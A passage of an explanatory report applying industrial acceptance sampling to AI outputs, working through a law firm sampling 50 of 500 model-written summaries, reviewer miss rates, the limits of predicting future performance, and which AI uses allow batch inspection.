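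These defects vary from unit to unit, unlike the Pentium's division fault, so every assumption about lamps applies again. A small sample is still a poor way to find them. If one machine in 1,000 has a bad core, a random sample of 80 machines has a 92% chance of containing no bad machines. Testing doesn't damage a server, so an operator can test every machine and repeat the tests as the machines age.

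### A week's summaries as a lot

So far, this report has compared a copy of the model, or the server it runs on, to a lamp. One can object that the unit should be the output, because customers buy summaries, translations and programs rather than copies. These outputs differ from one another just as lamps do, so acceptance sampling should work on them after all.

For finished work, the objection is correct. Suppose a model summarises 500 documents for a law firm in a week, and nobody relies on the summaries until a reviewer has approved them. The 500 summaries already exist, so the reviewer can number them and draw 50 at random, approving the whole set only if none of the 50 contains a serious error. If ten of the 500 are bad, the chance that the reviewer draws none of them is:

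(450/500) × (449/499) × … × (441/491) ≈ 0.35

Each of the ten factors is the chance that one more bad summary is among the 450 that the reviewer does not read. The calculation for other numbers of bad summaries gives points on the plan's operating characteristic curve:

| Bad summaries among the 500 | Chance that the sample contains none |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 20 | 12% |
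| 30 | 4% |

If the reviewer reads a sample of 50 summaries and finds no errors, the firm can therefore be 95% confident that the set contains no more than 27 bad ones. To keep the chance of approving a set with ten bad summaries to 5% or less, the reviewer has to read about 130.

These figures don't depend on why the summaries are bad. The ten might have come from one faulty server on Tuesday afternoon, or from ten documents about the same difficult case. Clustering like this would shrink the effective sample size in a forecast, but here the errors are already in the pile, and a random sample is just as likely to include them however they arose. The reviewer doesn't need an operational profile either, because the sample is drawn from the week's real documents.

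The firm can go further and treat a failed set as the Bell inspectors did. If the sample contains an error, the reviewer reads all 500 summaries and corrects the bad ones. With ten bad summaries, the firm approves the set without correction 35% of the time, which leaves an average of 3.5 bad summaries per week. That average never goes higher, however badly the model performs, because a set with fewer bad summaries has fewer to miss and the sample is more likely to catch a set with more. In a week with ten bad summaries, the reviewer reads an average of about 295 summaries beyond the original 50.

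### What the inspector has to recognise

This guarantee holds only if the reviewer recognises every error. If the reviewer notices only half of the bad summaries in the sample, the chance of approving a set with ten bad ones rises from 35% to about 60%. A summary may read well but omit the most important clause, which the reviewer can discover only by reading the original document, so careful inspection may take nearly as long as writing the summary.

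A second language model is a cheaper reviewer, but it may make the same mistakes as the first, as Kim and colleagues found with models that judged other models' answers. The firm can measure how many errors the second model misses by having a person check some of the same summaries.

### This week's work and next week's

If the reviewer reads all 500 of this week's summaries and finds no errors, the firm knows that the set is sound and can approve it. Trusting the model next week requires a prediction, for which the 500 are only a sample of what the model might produce. By the formula from Sizewell B, the firm can conclude with 95% confidence only that the model's failure rate is at most about 0.6%. At that rate, the next 500 summaries would include an average of three bad ones.

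Even that limit holds only if the 500 count as independent draws from the same kind of documents that will arrive next week, and if the model and its servers stay the same. If the firm takes on a client whose contracts are in another language, the old result no longer applies. The ISO rules let inspectors skip some lots from a supplier with a good record, and a firm may want to do the same after ten clean weeks. Skipping also relies on a prediction that new work will be like the old, so the firm should return to full sampling whenever the model, its instructions, the host or the type of document changes.

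Some uses of AI allow this kind of inspection because the work can wait. A publisher can hold back a batch of translated manuals until someone has checked a sample, and an archive can do the same with transcriptions, or an accounts department with coded invoices. Researchers can check a sample of a model's labels before they analyse the data. Generated programs are especially suitable when automatic tests can check them, although the tests cover only the inputs somebody has chosen.

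A driverless car can't hold its steering decisions for batch approval, and a reactor's shutdown signal can't wait for review. People read a chatbot's replies as soon as they appear, so a company that samples last week's conversations can estimate how many went wrong and perhaps contact the affected users, but it can't reject the lot.

Whether sampling can work for an AI agent depends on how a company sets it up. An agent that deletes files directly leaves nothing to inspect beforehand. If it first prepares a list of 500 proposed deletions, a person can check a sample and reject the whole list if too many are wrong. That is sensible when a few wrong deletions would do little harm. When a single one would be a disaster, someone has to check all 500, because a sample of 50 would miss it nine times in ten (the table's first row).
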